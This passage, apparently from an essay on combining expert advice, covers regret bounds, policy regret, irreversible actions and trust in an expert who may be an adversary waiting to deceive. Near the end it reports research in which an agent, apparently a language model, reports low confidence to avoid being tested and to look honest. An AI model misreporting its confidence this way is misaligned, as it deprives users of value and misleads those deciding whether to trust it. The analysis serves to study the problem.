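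The town's total logarithmic loss is 5.98, lower than the honest hydrologist's 6.47. But if the eleventh season matters five times as much as the others, the town loses 50 from the needless evacuation, nearly twice what it had gained. It ends up worse off for consulting the adversary, even though the guarantee held throughout.

### Following experts' actions

The town can instead let each expert recommend an action and judge him by the results. It scales the losses to lie between 0 and 1, and after each round it multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η controls how quickly the weights change. It then picks one expert to follow at random, with probability proportional to his weight. As in calibration, random choice matters because an adversary who could predict whom the town would follow could make that expert wrong every time.

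With T rounds and the best choice of η, the town's expected regret is at most

√(T ln N / 2).

The regret grows with the square root of T because of luck. Even if all the experts are equally good, one of them will be ahead after T rounds by an amount that grows roughly as √T, and the town couldn't have known in advance which one.

This method requires the town to know how every recommendation would have turned out. It can look this up in its payoff table once it knows whether the river flooded. The energy company learns only about the investment it makes, so it has to spend some rounds trying actions that look worse. For a standard method with k actions, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, give a bound of

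√(7Tk ln k).

The number of actions now appears outside the logarithm as well, so having many actions raises the bound much more. The bounds for ten experts or ten actions are as follows.

| Rounds | Forecasts, logarithmic loss | Actions, all results known | Actions, only the chosen result known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 34 | 401 |
| 100,000 | 2.3 | 339 | 4,015 |

The first column isn't directly comparable with the others. Logarithmic loss has no upper limit in a single round, while the action losses are at most 1. A small forecasting error can also lead to the wrong action when two actions are almost equally good. Suppose one of the ten forecasters always gives the true probabilities, and the principal acts on the weighted average. The forecasting guarantee then implies only that her expected excess loss from these actions is at most √(2T ln N), which is 68 after 1,000 rounds.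 This bound again grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so the table doesn't support asking for probabilities instead of actions.

The action bounds also scale with the largest possible loss in one round. If one season's loss can be 100 times an ordinary season's, the town must multiply the bound by 100 to express it in ordinary seasons' losses.

### Harm that doesn't count as regret

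Regret compares experts on the events that occurred, which makes sense for rain and floods because the town's actions don't cause them. De Farias and Megiddo point out in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment* that when actions do affect events, following a different expert might have led to different events.

They use the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. A player who always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round. She has no regret, because defecting was the best reply to each of her opponent's moves. If she always cooperated, she would get 3 every round but have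 a regret of 2 per round, since she could have got 5 by defecting against the same moves. An algorithm that minimises regret therefore learns to defect.

An expert can exploit this with an irreversible action. Suppose he recommends that the town fill in an old relief channel and sell the land. This is worth 1 more than doing nothing this season, whether or not the river floods, but it lowers the payoff of every action by 5 in every later season. Over 100 seasons, the town loses 494 compared with leaving the channel alone.

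None of this harm counts as regret, because from the second season on every expert's recommendations are worth 5 less, including those of experts who would have kept the channel. The expert who recommended filling it in is 1 ahead of an expert who always recommends doing nothing, so his weight goes up.

Honest state forecasts don't prevent this mistake if the town's payoff table covers only one season, because in both states filling in the channel then looks better than doing nothing. The town has to include the later losses in the table. If it lets the expert choose the action, it may never consider those losses.

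Arora and colleagues propose a measure that does count them, called policy regret. It is the decision maker's total loss minus what her total loss would have been if she had taken the best single action from the start, including all the effects of that choice. For the channel, policy regret is 494.

No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret in general. The proof also uses an irreversible first step. Suppose the decision maker has probability p of starting with action A. Her opponent gives every action a loss of 0 in the first round. In each later round, every action has a loss of 1 if she started with A and 0 if she didn't. Over T rounds, her ordinary regret is zero, but her expected policy regret is about pT. She can't learn to avoid this because only her first action affects her losses.

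She can do better if the effects of her actions wear off. If they last at most m rounds, Arora and colleagues have her repeat each action for a batch of more than m rounds and judge it by its average loss over the batch. Her policy regret then grows as T^(2/3), while ordinary regret grows as √T. With four actions whose effects last one extra round, the bound on policy regret after a million rounds is about 0.07 per round, compared with 0.006 for ordinary regret.

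De Farias and Megiddo's similar algorithm follows one expert for a stretch of rounds, makes the stretch longer each time it returns to him, and judges him only by the payoffs it received while following him. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it can learn that cooperating gives higher payoffs. In the long run it does as well as the best expert if each expert's average payoff doesn't depend on what happened before the algorithm followed him. Filling in the channel violates this condition because every expert does worse afterwards.

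They use a game to show why some such condition is necessary. The opponent has a secret sequence of heads and tails. If the player's first moves match it, he lets her win every later round. Otherwise, he plays at random forever. One of her experts may know the sequence, but if it has ten moves, she has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing it, and she can't try again.

### Estimating honesty from a record

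A learner who treats an expert's record as accurate can do worse as she sees more of it. Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues (2025) show in *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert* that an adversary can make her "confidently wrong" by mixing enough misleading results with the real ones. Her losses then grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

For example, suppose the best treatment for a disease cures 80% of patients. The learner also thinks it possible that a different treatment is best and cures 60%. If fewer than about 47% of the results she sees come from a source with a 60% cure rate, she eventually identifies the right treatment. If more do, she gets closer to certainty in the wrong one as she sees more results.

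The remedy mentioned earlier, having the learner also estimate the expert's trustworthiness, helped in simulations with an expert who was unreliable but not hostile, acting optimally half the time and at random otherwise. A learner who trusted him completely kept losing, while one who also estimated his reliability learned to rely on her own experience when his results were misleading.

The remedy assumes that the expert can't fabricate results and that his behaviour never changes, so it doesn't cover an enemy who waits to deceive. Suppose a learner starts by considering every rate of honesty from 0 to 1 equally likely. After 100 honest seasons, she puts the probability that the next one will be honest at 0.99. The town in the earlier example saw the same record, but it knew that an enemy would also be honest while waiting for a more important season, so it still put the probability that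 the hydrologist was a friend at 0.8.

Arghal and colleagues let the agent choose its reports with its future reputation in mind. The user learns how well the agent performs only if she gives it the task, so an agent that expects to fail can avoid being tested by reporting low confidence. If dishonest agents always claim high confidence, reporting low confidence also makes the agent look honest, and the user trusts it next time. The agent gives up one fee but gains that trust without having to succeed at a task.

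They then calculated that, over two rounds, the language model's actual reporting would deprive a user of 68% of what she could have gained by delegating. Of that loss, 71% came from information the reports no longer contained, so she couldn't have recovered that part by reading them more sceptically.

### What a good record justifies under each arrangement

A record of accurate state forecasts justifies relying on an expert for similar decisions with similar stakes, where an enemy would already have had as much reason to lie, but not for a much more important decision. In the earlier example, the town needed to be more than 99.91% sure of the hydrologist before it evacuated and sold the houses for scrap on his word. If an enemy would have waited until that decision to lie, no number of accurate forecasts can raise the town's trust from 0.8 to that level. The town would need evidence from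 someone else, or an action it could reverse.

With conditional forecasts, even twenty years of being right about barriers would not test what an expert says about demolition.

Under direct selection, the value of an expert's record depends on which actions were on the menu. A hydrologist who could only do nothing or evacuate the town has shown nothing about whether he would demolish it if he could. If demolition were on the menu and the damage were permanent, an enemy would gain nothing by waiting, because demolishing the town now would cause this season's damage as well as all the later damage. A single season without demolition would then be strong evidence that the hydrologist isn't an enemy. The town can therefore learn more about an expert from one season with an unrestricted menu than from years of forecasts, but only by risking its own destruction.
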